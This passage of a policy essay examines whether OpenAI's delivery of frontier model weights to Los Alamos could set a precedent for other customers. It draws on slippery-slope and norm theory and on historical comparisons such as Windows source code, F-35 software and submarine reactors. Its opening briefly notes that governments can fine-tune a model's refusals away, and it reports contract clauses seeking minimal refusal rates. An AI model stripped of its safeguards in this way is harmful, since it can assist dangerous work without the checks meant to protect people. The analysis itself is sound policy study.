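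A government can also train away the model's refusals. Grogan recounts that OpenAI, before releasing a model, made versions of it that did not refuse requests in particular dangerous fields, to test what an attacker might do. A government laboratory could use the same method. For an agency that wants few refusals, a sufficiently capable open model is more convenient than a closed one that comes with a contract and a review of use cases.

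Agencies that don't want to assemble such a system themselves can buy one. Nvidia's *Open Models, Closed Environments* describes a system based on its Nemotron models and offered by Palantir, a software company that works for the US military. Agencies can run customised versions of the models on their own air-gapped machines, train them on their own data and own the resulting weights. They would still depend on Palantir's software to control who sees which data. If Palantir withdrew, an agency could keep its model but might have to replace much of the system around it.

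Nvidia claims that strong open models, with software designed for the task, "can deliver frontier capabilities", but its announcement gives no test results, and it sells the chips these systems run on. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones. The practical gap is probably wider for a US weapons laboratory, because the leading open models are Chinese and officials may not trust them with classified work. OpenAI has also released several generations of closed models since its open-weight gpt-oss models.

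The gap hardly matters for some work, such as summarising old reports and extracting keywords. These tasks do not need the best model, and training a model on the agency's own documents can improve it. The gap matters more for difficult physics or for finding security flaws before an adversary does, where a slightly better model may solve a problem that a weaker one cannot.

### Have open weights already settled who controls AI?

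Grogan argues that, at least for governments, gpt-oss had "already resolved the governance problem at its source" before the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out. Grogan claims that open models have caught up with closed ones for most tasks, because expensive training no longer gives a developer a lasting lead. A government that holds open weights doesn't have to negotiate a usage policy or worry about the developer's finances, and it can use its own cleared staff.

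The argument about control holds for any model that the government has already downloaded, because no developer can switch off gpt-oss on an air-gapped machine. But Grogan's evidence that open models have caught up is old. It includes Meta's Llama 3 matching GPT-4, and a Chinese model from January 2025, DeepSeek-R1, matching OpenAI's o1. That same month, OpenAI named o1 as a candidate for Venado, but it later delivered the weights of a newer model. By dealing with the developer, Los Alamos got a better model than the open one that had matched o1.

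The government's later behaviour also suggests that open-weight models did not meet all its needs. Even after the Pentagon told its staff to remove Anthropic's products, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying the company's Mythos model. They could have used gpt-oss or Nemotron without dealing with Anthropic. The most likely explanation is that no open model was good enough for the work they had in mind.

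Grogan's argument also has a difficulty with supply, because the US government controls the open models it has but cannot make a company publish the next one. OpenAI, Nvidia or Meta could keep a future model closed for commercial or safety reasons. The government would then have to bargain with the developer, keep using an older American model or consider a Chinese one. Grogan notes that Chinese institutions had produced most of the leading open reasoning models as of early 2026, and treats a model's origin as a current concern for defence suppliers.

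The same lag also weakens the case for a single delivery. If the best open models are only months behind the best closed ones, they are now ahead of o3, which reached Los Alamos in May 2025. Unless OpenAI has replaced it, the laboratory may be guarding a closed model that is less capable than one it could download, if it were willing to use a Chinese model. A delivered copy loses its advantage once open models catch up, so a government that wants to keep the advantage will need new deliveries every year or so.

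## How could one delivery lead to demands for more?

The copy of the weights at Los Alamos could make it harder for developers to refuse other customers. An allied government, a bank, or a sovereign cloud provider, which keeps its cloud computing under one country's law, might cite that copy in a negotiation. A rival developer might also decide that it has to offer its weights too. New deliveries to Los Alamos itself would do little to weaken the norm, because the customer and the reasons would stay the same.

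### The precedent argument

Slippery-slope arguments have a poor reputation, since anyone can claim that one thing leads to another. The legal scholar Volokh (2003), in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, tried to work out when they are sound. Volokh counts as a slippery slope any case in which decision A, which you may like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. On that definition, the argument about Los Alamos runs as follows:

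1. OpenAI put the weights of a frontier model on a machine that a customer runs.
2. Because it did, other customers are more likely to ask for weights, or developers find it harder to refuse them.
3. The effect is strong enough that some developer will make a delivery it would otherwise have refused.
4. Therefore, the Los Alamos delivery weakens the norm against giving customers the weights.

The public record supports the first premise well. The other two are open to doubt, and the third can fail even if the second is true, because customers can ask for the weights and not get them. Volokh notes that slippery slopes are unlikely when decision-makers are well informed and have simple, stable preferences. Under those conditions, a later step that is unpopular today will still be unpopular after the first step. So anyone who makes the precedent argument has to name something that the delivery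 changed.

### Showing that it can be done

Before 2025, a developer could tell a ministry that its best model worked only in its own data centres or a cloud partner's. OpenAI can't say that any more, and the same claim would sound less convincing from other developers.

Proof that a developer can deliver weights leads to more deliveries only if customers had been accepting refusals because they thought delivery was impossible. That probably wasn't their main reason. Amazon and Google already hosted copies of Claude, so buyers knew that a frontier model could run on another company's machines. The Los Alamos delivery showed that one could also run with no connection to its developer. A developer that refuses because it fears theft or copying can keep refusing, since the delivery doesn't make either less likely.

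A working example can win over people who liked an idea but doubted it could be done. Volokh describes how a modest school voucher scheme might win support for a larger one, and adds that a total failure would make voters more sceptical. Similarly, years without a known leak from Venado would reassure other buyers and developers, while a theft would probably set back every later request. Buyers may be too easily reassured, though, because a classified site might not announce a leak.

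A first step can also make the next one look less extreme. In *The Attitude-Altering Slippery Slope and Extremeness Aversion Behavioral Effects*, an extract from the same article, Volokh gives the example of a ban on small, cheap handguns. Once it is law, a ban on all handguns becomes the middle option between the existing law and a ban on every firearm. Likewise, once a US weapons laboratory has a copy of the weights, giving one to an allied defence ministry may start to look moderate compared with giving one to a bank.

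### Reusing the package

A first step can make the next one cheaper without changing anyone's principles. Volokh imagines a town that is considering street cameras. A fifth of voters oppose them, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and the rest want both. But 30% of the people who want cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition gets 42% of the vote and fails. Plain cameras get 56% and pass, with the help of voters who don't want face recognition. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection about cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60%, which is the result those voters liked least.

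Installing o3 at Los Alamos required getting the model to run on Venado's chips without any link to OpenAI's systems, agreeing a contract and obtaining security approval. A second customer with similar hardware could benefit from much of that work. This would make further deliveries more likely only if the burden of preparation had been holding them back and most of the work can be reused.

Neither OpenAI nor the laboratory has published the cost, but there are reasons to doubt it was decisive. A company that has spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training probably worries more about losing the model than about a few months of its engineers' time. Each new model also needs some new preparation, and each classified site needs its own approval.

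Pentagon buying rules could turn occasional deliveries of weights into routine ones. In a January 2026 memo, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its AI office to get the latest models to users within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for future purchases. A developer that met the deadline by carrying files to air-gapped sites would make so many deliveries that it would surely build a standard package, which it could then sell to others. But the deadline also favours cloud hosting, because a cloud company can install one update for many users at once.

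### Claims to equal treatment

Allies may argue that it is unfair to give one government the weights and refuse another that is just as trustworthy. Volokh shows that such claims can work even when most people see a good reason for the difference. His example is again school vouchers, with a rule that any change needs 55% support. A proposal to fund all private schools fails with 50%, but one to fund only secular schools passes with 60%. Then a fifth of the voters, who would have preferred no vouchers at all, decide that leaving out religious schools is worse than including them, and with their votes the broader scheme passes with 60%.

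Something similar could happen inside a developer or a government. An official who opposed the delivery to Los Alamos might think, now that it has happened, that refusing the British would harm the alliance more than a second copy would harm security.

Who can claim equal treatment depends on the reason given for the first decision. Rizzo and Whitman's article *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* treats slippery slopes as working mainly through the justifications people give for their actions. Volokh describes how this happened with assisted suicide in the Netherlands. Dutch courts first declined to punish doctors who helped terminally ill patients to die. They then extended this leniency to patients who were suffering unbearably but not dying, and later to mental suffering, because they considered the source of the suffering irrelevant.

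OpenAI justified its work with the laboratories by citing their role in reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials, and its own commitment to national security. Britain and France also have nuclear weapons and could make nearly the same case for their own laboratories. If OpenAI meant only US national security, an ally's claim is much weaker. A bank can't make either argument, but it could argue more generally that it is a careful customer.

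The main obstacle is that nobody can force a developer to be consistent. Dutch judges had to give reasons and treat like cases alike, but OpenAI can refuse an ally without explaining itself. The ally can then only use whatever leverage it has as a customer or regulator.

### Rivals that match the offer

The Pentagon has several AI suppliers and can use competition among them to get better terms. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes parallel contracts from July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. If one company delivers weights and wins work because of it, the others have a reason to do the same.

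Events in 2026 show how quickly a government can replace a supplier that refuses a demand. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, reports that OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement hours after the department moved to exclude Anthropic for refusing to drop its limits on use. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that at least one other company, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." By May, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), the Pentagon had also given contracts to SpaceX, which had merged with xAI, and to Reflection AI, a start-up that had not yet announced a commercial product. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported in September that the Pentagon had nearly finished replacing Anthropic.

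However, that dispute was about what the Pentagon could do with a model, not who held the files. OpenAI won its agreement with a cloud-only deployment. According to Tillipman, the company says it controls access, runs and updates its own classifiers, and keeps cleared staff involved. So the Pentagon, one of the world's most demanding customers, accepted a hosted copy from a company that had already delivered weights to Los Alamos. That is fairly strong evidence against this route, at least for the Pentagon.

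Rivals will match a delivery only if supplying weights helps them win contracts. Some people on the buyers' side care about getting the weights. DefenseScoop reported that Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI work, wanted to know whether the four companies had supplied their raw weights. But a developer with a clearly better model can still refuse. Altman hoped that having the best models would make the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and the same advantage could help a developer keep its weights.

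### Contract terms that spread

Government lawyers often reuse wording, so a clause that one agency obtains may appear in another agency's contracts. For example, according to TheZvi's *A Tale of Three Contracts*, Anthropic's original Pentagon contract had no "any lawful use" clause, and the department asked for one later. The January 2026 memo ordered officials to put that clause in every contract for AI services within 180 days.

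By early March the General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, had drafted a similar clause. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause*, a law firm's analysis, describes an irrevocable licence for the government to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". Tillipman notes that the draft would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's own policies. The wording had spread from military to civilian buying in about two months.

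After the companies pushed back, GSA's June draft limited the government's licence to the purposes of each contract and expressly stated that a contractor does not have to disclose its model weights, according to *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), by another law firm, Crowell & Moring. The draft was published for comment and was not yet binding. It would not stop a developer from handing over weights voluntarily, but a developer could cite it if an agency asked for them.

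A custody clause can spread in this way only if other buyers learn of it. The memo and the civilian drafts were public, but the terms of the Los Alamos agreement are not. US officials who know those terms might reuse them elsewhere, and OpenAI's lawyers might base a new contract on the old one. A foreign ministry, however, would have to ask for terms it has never seen. It would also have no right to them because, as Tillipman points out, such agreements bind only the parties that signed them.

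A developer may also be able to get a term removed. OpenAI told Biddle that it had rejected the Pentagon's clause on "minimal refusal rates" and that the signed contract doesn't contain it. The evidence is disputed, because a Justice Department lawyer confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later.

### When an exception keeps a rule alive

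One departure from a norm doesn't necessarily weaken it. Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. They suggest looking for evidence of a norm in how people justify their actions. When the United States explained why it had to keep using land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognised a growing norm against them, because without the norm it would have had nothing to explain.

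By that measure, the evidence from Los Alamos is weak. OpenAI justified the partnership by calling the nuclear work "highly consequential", which explains why it would help a weapons laboratory but not why it would let the weights leave its control. This suggests that OpenAI expected criticism for doing military work but little for giving up custody of the weights. Perhaps it thought that a classified network was explanation enough, or perhaps the norm was too weak to require an explanation.

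The perceived reason for a delivery also affects later requests. In *Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, another extract from the 2003 article, Volokh argues that a decision changes people's attitudes through what they think justified it. If other buyers believe that Los Alamos got the weights because nuclear weapons data cannot go anywhere else, the exception leaves the rule largely intact, since few of them have such data. But if they believe Los Alamos got the weights because it was an important customer that asked, they have a reason to ask too.

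A developer can try to establish in advance what a delivery means. Volokh discusses people who support traffic cameras but oppose fining a car's owner for another driver's offence. He suggests they could write a ban on such fines into the law that allows the cameras. Later legislators could repeal the ban, but it would have some moral and political weight. When it delivers weights to a government, a developer could likewise announce which customers it will not supply.

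Finnemore and Sikkink also found that new norms rarely spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted them. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach twenty states, by 1930, and then about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. The one-third figure doesn't apply directly to AI, because it describes how norms arise among dozens of states, and there are so few leading closed developers that a third of them is one or two companies.

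Finnemore and Sikkink's idea of a "critical state" carries over better. For land mines, these were countries such as France and Britain that produced the weapons. A frontier developer is critical to a norm on frontier weights in the same sense, and OpenAI certainly qualifies. Yet the ban on land mines spread even though the United States refused to join the treaty, so a norm can survive without one of its most important members. But the land-mine ban had a clear text and an organised campaign, both of which the custody norm lacks, and they cite research which found that clear, specific norms tend to be more effective than vague ones.

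### What sets a weapons laboratory apart

If an ally or a bank asks for weights too, the obvious reply is that Los Alamos is a special case. People with security clearances do the laboratory's classified work on a guarded site, and anyone who leaks secrets risks prison. A bank has background checks and locked doors, but it can't investigate its staff the way a government does.

The distinction is sound for most companies, though it is less clear-cut than it looks, because a contractor runs Los Alamos and stealing trade secrets from a bank is also a crime. The reply does little to protect the norm against requests from close allies such as Britain, whose weapons laboratories also have clearances, guards and secrecy laws.

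Volokh would add that a sound line isn't enough, because other people must also keep to it. In the voting examples, the people who wanted only the first step lost control of the later ones. OpenAI is in a stronger position with its own models, since it made the first decision and will also make the next one. But it cannot decide for xAI or Google, and its own leaders may change their minds under commercial or political pressure.

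### Demand with causes of its own

Even if many deliveries followed the one to Los Alamos, it might not have caused them. Governments have long wanted sensitive data to stay under their own law, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic gave them another reason to want local control. Tillipman cites a *Washington Post* report that commanders had come to depend on Claude so heavily that the administration would use government powers to keep it if Anthropic told them to stop using it. A foreign government has no such powers over an American company, so it could conclude that it needs its own copy even if it knew nothing about Venado.

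The history of women's suffrage shows how researchers can distinguish domestic demand from imitation. Finnemore and Sikkink report that before 1930, no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Afterwards, countries did so even without that pressure, which suggests they were responding to other countries. For AI, the comparable sign of imitation would be requests for weights from buyers that have no secret data, a reliable connection and no particular reason to fear being cut off.

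### Three tests of causation

The most direct evidence that the delivery led to later demands would be buyers citing Los Alamos when they ask for weights. This wouldn't be proof, because negotiators cite any precedent that helps them, even for things they already wanted. A lack of public citations would be even weaker evidence that the delivery had no effect, since most negotiations are private. Some of the effects also work entirely through developers. A customer can benefit from OpenAI's earlier packaging work without knowing about the Los Alamos delivery, so evidence of these effects would have to come from developers' own offers and costs.

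**Did the requests come afterward?** Los Alamos National Laboratory announced its plan on 30 January 2025, so the public news could not have influenced other buyers before then. Some may have noticed only after the August launch or Vox's story in April 2026. If a buyer was already asking for weights in 2024, Los Alamos did not cause the request.

A later request would be consistent with the precedent argument but wouldn't prove it. Volokh notes that gun registration came before confiscation in England, New York City and Australia, but that we still can't be sure registration helped cause confiscation. Knowing when requests became more frequent would be more informative. A rise in the second half of 2025 would fit the precedent argument, while a rise that began after February 2026 would point at least as much to the Anthropic dispute.

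The form of supply that buyers request can help show whether they are following an earlier delivery. Los Alamos probably received the weight files themselves, and a buyer that insists on the same may well be following its example. A buyer that asks for a sealed appliance or a hosted copy inside its borders wants local control, and could have wanted it without any precedent. The comparison should use buyers' first requests, where known, because a ministry that demanded the files may have settled for an appliance.

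## What happened when other guarded technology was shared with one government?

Governments sought access to three closely guarded technologies, with different results. Microsoft, which had long kept the Windows source code to itself, let dozens of governments read it. The Pentagon refused to give any partner the code for its F-35 fighter. The United States shared its submarine reactors with Britain, but waited 63 years before agreeing to share submarine propulsion on a similar scale with a second country. Demand was much the same each time, so the outcomes depended mainly on what the seller would lose by refusing, what it could offer instead and who else had to agree.

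### Windows source code

Programmers write software as source code, which a compiler turns into a version that computers can run but people can hardly read. Governments that bought Windows got only the compiled version, so they could not easily check it for dangerous flaws or back doors.

On 14 January 2003, Microsoft announced the Government Security Program, which let governments review the source code free of charge (Microsoft, 2003). NATO had already signed, as had Atlas, a Russian organisation acting with the authority of the government's communications agency. Microsoft announced Britain's agreement on 31 January (Microsoft, 2003). China followed on 28 February, when Microsoft was in talks with more than 30 other countries, territories and organisations (Microsoft, 2003).

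Russia was among the first to sign and Microsoft counted China as the fourth, so trust does not explain that order. The firmest limit was legal. Route Fifty's *Microsoft to let national governments review source code* (2003) reported that the programme excluded countries under a US trade embargo, such as Cuba and Iran.

This is also not a clear example of one exception leading to others, because Microsoft was already talking to more than 20 countries when it announced the first agreements. Those countries were not reacting to the news. Microsoft had designed the programme for governments in general and already had an older, narrower one. The rise from 20 to 30 countries in six weeks could reflect imitation or just publicity.

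The programme gave governments few rights. British agencies could inspect the code line by line and simulate attacks on it, and Chinese reviewers accessed it online with a smart card. Under the older licence, governments could read the code but not compile it with their own changes. Directions on Microsoft's *Government Access to Source Code Expanded* (2003) reported that the new licence also let security agencies modify security features, although they had to visit Microsoft's campus to see the most sensitive code. Microsoft's launch announcement mentioned only a right to review the code.

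Even so, access spread within a member country. In September 2003, seven months after joining, China opened a review laboratory in Beijing. According to Microsoft's *China Information Technology Security Certification Center Source Code Review Lab Opened* (2003), seven more Chinese institutes and companies signed up at the opening and gained controlled access through the laboratory. This raised the number of Chinese organisations with access from one to eight.

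Microsoft probably started the programme mainly because of competition from Linux, an operating system whose source code anyone may read and change. eWeek's *Microsoft Launches Government Security Program* counted more than 75 government customers that had switched to Linux before German authorities did, and listed the US Air Force and Chinese agencies among Linux users. The Mail & Guardian's *Microsoft gives govts access to Windows code* (2003) described the programme as an attempt to limit such switching. In Microsoft's own announcement, the head of Atlas said the lack of source code had made Russian authorities less willing to use the company's products. Microsoft was losing sales by withholding the code, and it could let officials read the code and still charge for Windows.

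The programme kept growing, and by September 2015 it had 44 agencies from 26 governments, according to NCI Agency (2015), which runs NATO's communications. Microsoft later counted more than 40 countries and international organisations. It also opened Transparency Centers for visiting officials, first in the United States and Belgium and then in Beijing. But governments did not gain more rights as more of them joined. Microsoft still describes its online access as read-only, with officials able to browse and search the code through a secure website.

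### The F-35's software

Britain, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey, Canada, Australia, Denmark and Norway helped pay to develop the F-35. Britain wanted the source code so that it could maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American involvement. Wolf (2009) reported for Reuters, in *US to withhold F-35 fighter software codes*, that Britain had threatened to scrap plans to buy as many as 138 F-35s.

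The threat seemed to work at first. Defense Industry Daily's *F-35 JSF Program* says the two governments reportedly reached an agreement in August 2006. But in November 2009 Jon Schreiber, who ran the programme's international affairs at the Pentagon, told Reuters that no partner would get the source code.

Instead, the United States planned a "reprogramming facility" to develop F-35 software and distribute upgrades to the other countries. Air & Space Forces Magazine named Eglin Air Force Base in Florida as a possible site. Partners could therefore get changes to their aircraft's software, but they would have to ask and wait.

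Britain's defence ministry responded mildly, saying in December that it had the data it needed at that stage. It expected to keep getting enough under the 2006 agreements for "operational sovereignty" (control over the use of its own aircraft). Reuters published the statement under the headline *UK confident U.S. will hand over F-35 fighter codes*. The headline overstated the ministry's claim, because a country can receive a great deal of data about an aircraft without getting its source code.

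Israel was not one of the eight but also wanted to make its own modifications. StrategyPage's *Information Warfare* (2009) reported that Britain and Israel had both threatened not to buy the F-35 without the code, but that both would probably buy it anyway. In return, the US Air Force would set up a service to modify the software quickly. Israel may have negotiated more since 2009.

The refusal held because the buyers had little leverage. They had already invested in the aircraft, and no other country was selling a Western stealth fighter. Although the partners had argued with Washington over sharing technology, none had left the programme by November 2009. The upgrade service also gave them part of what they wanted. Because the Pentagon had refused even Britain, no other partner could complain of unequal treatment.

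The dispute also shows that buyers don't need a precedent to make such a demand. Britain asked for the F-35 code before any partner had received it.

### A reactor for Britain

In the early 1950s, Britain was trying to develop a nuclear reactor that would let its submarines stay under water for months, without having to come up for air as diesel submarines do. It worked without American help because a US law of 1946 had stopped all transfers of nuclear technology. Jones (2021), in *United Kingdom Submarine Nuclear Propulsion*, describes how that changed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. Britain's prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed pooling defence resources, and within weeks President Eisenhower issued a directive on nuclear collaboration.

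The United States and Britain signed their agreement on 3 July 1958, and it took effect on 4 August. The text, published in the United Nations Treaty Series as *Agreement for co-operation on the uses of atomic energy for mutual defense* (1959), allowed Britain to buy "one complete submarine nuclear propulsion plant" and replacement fuel for ten years. Britain also received the classified information it needed to build and operate such a plant. It could use all this only for defence plans in both countries' interest, and could not pass any of it to another country without American consent.

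Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the US Navy's reactor programme, suggested that Britain buy a whole plant, partly to free his staff from British engineers' many questions. He correctly expected that Britain would be able to build and improve its own reactors once it had the first one. The American reactor went into HMS *Dreadnought*, which the Royal Navy commissioned in 1963, and British engineers started up their own version of its core in January 1965. Of the 32 nuclear submarines Britain had built by 2021, all but *Dreadnought* had British reactors.

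Britain might have got a submarine to sea without the sale. Jack Edwards, a scientist on the British project, wrote some forty years later that doing so would have taken about two years longer and that the result would not have been as good. According to Jones, the two navies did not cooperate on propulsion again until the mid-1990s.

### France and Canada ask next

France also wanted American help with nuclear submarines. Time magazine reported in the early 1960s that the United States would sell France one for $63 million, four years after Eisenhower first promised one and met opposition in Congress. France ended up designing its own reactor. Fayet and Lozier (2023) write in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion* that the United States long refused to help and then supplied enriched uranium, which let the French programme move forward. Fuel was less help than a reactor, but it was enough for a country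 with its own nuclear engineers, and France launched its first nuclear-powered missile submarine in 1967.

Canada came closer to acquiring the technology itself. In June 1987 it announced that it would buy 10 to 12 nuclear submarines of either French or British design. The British reactor descended from one that the United States had sold to Britain in 1958, and under the terms of that sale Britain still needed American permission to sell it to Canada.

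Brubaker, who represented the office of the US defence secretary, describes what followed in *Taking a Dive for a Friend* (1990). The office opposed the transfer because defence officials thought it would set a damaging precedent. No country had yet used a provision that lets states withdraw nuclear material from international inspection for use in submarines. The officials also worried about Brazil and Argentina, which were using submarine projects to justify uninspected nuclear programmes. The State Department disagreed, because Canada had an excellent record on non-proliferation and other countries seemed unlikely to follow its example.

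President Reagan approved the transfer in April 1988, after a personal letter from Margaret Thatcher. As far as officials knew, nobody had prepared a formal decision paper for him. The opponents had lost but still had to negotiate the details. For more than six months, American officials described to the Canadians what it takes to run naval reactors safely, from certifying operators to testing components. Canada accepted the conditions they drafted, which were so demanding that few had expected it to.

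Canada gave up its submarine plan in May 1989, so the exception was not extended to it even though the president had agreed. The industrial costs had turned out to be billions of dollars higher than the Canadian government had realised, and by February 71% of Canadians opposed the submarines. The US Senate's armed services committee had also set tough conditions for any new agreement. Brubaker thought the negotiations had taught the Canadians a lot about the costs, but did not know how far this influenced their decision. A ministry or bank that asks for weights could similarly drop its request after learning what it costs to guard and run them.

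### The "one-off" for Australia

In September 2021, the United States, Britain and Australia announced AUKUS, a security partnership whose first project was to provide Australia with nuclear-powered submarines. In the White House's *Background Press Call on AUKUS* (2021), a reporter asked whether France, New Zealand or others might join. A senior official replied that the United States had shared this technology only once before, with Britain, and that it viewed sharing it again as "a one-off" and in many respects an exception to policy.

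The US government kept to that position for a while. After the three countries settled the details in March 2023, it said it would not share its propulsion technology with any other country, according to Naval Technology's *Why Did the US Tighten Controls on Nuclear Propulsion?* (2023). When asked about South Korea in June 2024, Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin said it was "highly doubtful" that the United States could take on another such project soon (The Korea Times, *US doubtful it could help Korea on nuclear-powered subs*, 2024).

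The "one-off" policy changed after about four years. President Trump met his South Korean counterpart on 29 October 2025, and the White House afterwards announced that the United States had "given approval" for South Korea to build nuclear-powered attack submarines. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United States pledges support for enrichment, reprocessing, and naval reactors* (2025) reproduces the wording.

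South Korea is asking for less than Australia got. It plans to buy small reactors itself and has American consent to fuel them with uranium enriched to below 20%, according to The Korea Times' *Arms review committee approves plan for nuclear-powered submarine project* (2026). It needs the fuel from Washington, much as France did. *Korea's nuclear submarine project faces hurdles despite key approval* (Bahk, 2026) reports that a South Korean official cited AUKUS as a precedent for a separate military agreement with the United States, which would avoid revising the two countries' civil nuclear agreement.

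This is the clearest case here of a government using an earlier exception to support its own request. But the official cited AUKUS for its legal form, and South Korea has other reasons for wanting such submarines, chiefly North Korea's submarines and missiles. The change of US president probably explains the approval better than AUKUS does, because AUKUS was already in place when Austin was so doubtful.

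As of November 2026, South Korea still had no agreement on fuel. Just Security's *Legal and Policy Options for a U.S-South Korea Nuclear Submarine Program* explains that a president cannot approve such cooperation alone, because the Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement that Congress can review and reject. Australia's submarines needed two agreements, one for sharing information and another for equipment and fuel, and a law authorising the transfer of American vessels. The procedure for South Korea will depend on the kind of agreement it seeks, and Bahk's sources expect closer scrutiny now that Democrats have won both chambers of Congress. Calling AUKUS a one-off did not stop a president from promising to share the technology again, but the law has so far prevented delivery.

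### How far the comparison with weights goes

Model weights differ from all three technologies in ways that affect how easily an exception can spread.

| | Windows source code | F-35 source code | Submarine reactor | Frontier model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a buyer has without it | A working copy of Windows | A working aircraft | A diesel submarine | Use of a hosted copy |
| What it adds | A way to check the code, and perhaps change security features | Software changes without American help | Months under water | The ability to run, retrain and copy the model |
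| Cost of another copy | Almost nothing | Almost nothing | Years of work by a nuclear industry | Almost nothing |
| Who decides | Microsoft | The US government | The US president and Congress | Each developer, for its own models |

Microsoft could satisfy governments by letting them read its code because they already had working copies of Windows and mainly wanted to know what was inside. An AI developer could likewise let a government's experts test a model closely on the developer's premises. That might reassure a ministry that worries about hidden flaws, but it would not help one that wants to use the model with secret data or fears losing access to it. Letting officials read the weights would be an odd compromise, because they would learn little from billions of numbers and would have the model if they could take a copy away.

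An F-35 sold to a foreign government is more like a sealed appliance. The customer flies it but depends on the seller for software changes. Several governments accepted this for an aircraft they expected to fly in wartime, which suggests that many would also accept a sealed appliance for AI. However, they had nowhere else to buy a comparable aircraft, while a government that dislikes one developer's AI appliance can try another developer or download an open-weight model.

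Sharing weights would be riskier than the reactor comparison suggests. Britain took more than six years after the 1958 agreement to start up its own version of the American core, and it could hardly have built submarines for Canada in secret. A ban on passing on weights, like the agreement's ban on passing on reactor technology, would be much harder to enforce because a custodian can copy weights unnoticed.

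Britain also learned to design its own reactors from the purchase, which reduced its need to ask again. A customer that receives weights does not learn how to train the next frontier model, so it will probably ask for that model's weights too.

The greatest difference between these cases and AI weights is in who can refuse to share the technology. The US government controlled American submarine reactor technology, and the law required a sharing agreement to go to Congress even after the president approved it. No similar law covers model weights, so a developer's own leaders can agree to deliver them much more easily. Microsoft is a closer precedent because it was a private company making its own decision. It opened its code when customers were leaving for a free alternative, as some of an AI developer's customers might leave for open-weight models. It gave up as little as it could and kept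 to roughly the same terms for two decades. But Microsoft could set those terms alone because nobody else could sell Windows. If one AI developer offers to simply hand over its weights, its rivals' customers may no longer be satisfied with only inspecting a model.

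## Have allies, sovereign clouds and companies asked for the same?

Customers outside the US government want to run closed frontier models in their own buildings, and since August 2025 Google has sold them a sealed appliance for doing so. None of the buyers who have explained their purchase said they wanted weight files they could read, and allied leaders have complained publicly about losing access to models, not about being refused the files. A defence ministry would probably ask for weights in private, so we can't tell from public statements whether anyone has. Those statements do show that demand for local control is older than the delivery to Los Alamos, and that a US order in June 2026 gave allies a much better reason for it.

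### Gemini in the customer's building

On 9 April 2025 Google announced that it would bring Gemini, its family of closed models, to Google Distributed Cloud, a version of its cloud that runs at the customer's site. Until then, according to *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025), organisations that had to keep their data on site could choose only from open-source models. Google had worked with Nvidia to get Gemini running on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and promised a public preview in the third quarter.

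Customers can choose an air-gapped version, which runs on hardware Google supplies, or a connected version, which runs on their own hardware (Sambi, 2026, *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud*). With the connected version, the customer buys and maintains machines of a type Google has certified, and Google installs and manages the software (Google Cloud, *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API*).

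Air-gapped Gemini became generally available on 27 August 2025, and the connected version entered preview. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) named five early users. Three are Singaporean government agencies: the Centre for Strategic Infocomm Technologies (CSIT), which works for the defence ministry; GovTech, which builds digital public services; and the Home Team Science and Technology Agency (HTX), which supplies technology to the police and other security services. The other two are KDDI, a Japanese telecoms company, and Liquid C2, an African cloud and security provider. Both companies sell computing to other organisations, so they may be using Gemini to offer local AI to their own customers, which would make them similar to sovereign clouds. SiliconANGLE did not report their plans.

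Singapore's reasons are the best documented. GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, said the agency wanted to process data from highly sensitive systems "in a specific datacentre within our control", according to Computer Weekly's *Google Cloud brings on-premise Gemini AI to Singapore*. DataCenterNews Asia Pacific reported that the three agencies planned to build AI agents for national security and policy work. Neither task requires reading the weights, so a sealed machine meets the need Goh described.

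A hosted copy also meets part of this demand. Google guaranteed that customers of its public cloud in Singapore could have Gemini 2.5 Flash process their data entirely within the country. GovTech runs confidential applications on that cloud where its rules allow a commercial service, and needs an appliance only for more sensitive ones. DBS, a Singaporean bank that ran about 30% of its traditional AI work on Google Cloud, also welcomed Google's new products, but Computer Weekly did not list it among the first users of the on-premises version.

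Samsung SDS, the Korean group's IT services company, gave a different reason. Its chief executive, Junhee Lee, said in Google's April 2026 announcement that running Gemini locally let the company predict breakdowns and control quality by analysing data from factory equipment in real time, without the delay of using a distant data centre. Lee also wanted to keep the company's intellectual property on site. Avoiding delay is a good reason to run the model locally, but again it does not require the customer to be able to open the weight files.

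Google's local customers do not necessarily get its best model. The August 2025 release did include a frontier model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the top of Google's general range, along with the smaller and cheaper 2.5 Flash. But in April 2026 Sambi announced that the "latest Gemini Flash models" were in preview for connected customers, without giving version numbers or mentioning a new Pro model for them. If the strongest models reach local customers late or never, these sales weaken the norm against giving customers frontier weights less than one might assume from the name "Gemini".

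The US government may have had access to air-gapped Gemini before it had o3. Shirodkar wrote in April 2025 that the air-gapped product was cleared for Secret and Top Secret work and that Gemini was "available" on it. But ITdaily reported at the time that all Gemini models had run only on Google's cloud servers, and the general release was still four months away. Google may have meant that agencies could order it, and Shirodkar named no US agency that had done so.

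### A single server from a third company

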